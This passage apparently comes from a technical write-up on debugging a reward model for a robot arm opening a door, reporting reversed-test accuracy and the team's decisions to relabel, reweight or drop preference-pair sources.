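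A reward model trained on all the pairs ranks 95 percent of held-out pairs correctly. The team then films new attempts for two reversed tests of 100 pairs each. In the first, a jerky arm opens the door and a smooth one misses the handle, and the model ranks 38 pairs correctly. In the second, a slow arm opens the door and a fast one misses the handle, and the model ranks 27 pairs correctly.

Retraining without the noise pairs raises the first result from 38 to 77, but the reward model then confuses flailing with near misses. Cutting the noise pairs to a quarter of the total weight raises the first result to 70 and avoids that confusion. Retraining without the judging model's pairs raises the second result from 27 to 74 and doesn't lower accuracy on real failures.

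The team decides as follows:

- **Expert above learner: relabel.** People rank the 400 late pairs again, which takes a little over an hour at ten seconds each. The 1,600 early pairs keep their labels and get a quarter of the total weight.
- **Noise injection: reweight.** The 3,000 close pairs go, and the other 7,000 together get a quarter of the weight.
- **Judging model: drop.** Its easy pairs mostly repeat what the noise pairs already teach, and its close pairs add a preference for speed.
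- **People: reweight.** The 500 original pairs and the 400 relabelled ones together get half the weight.
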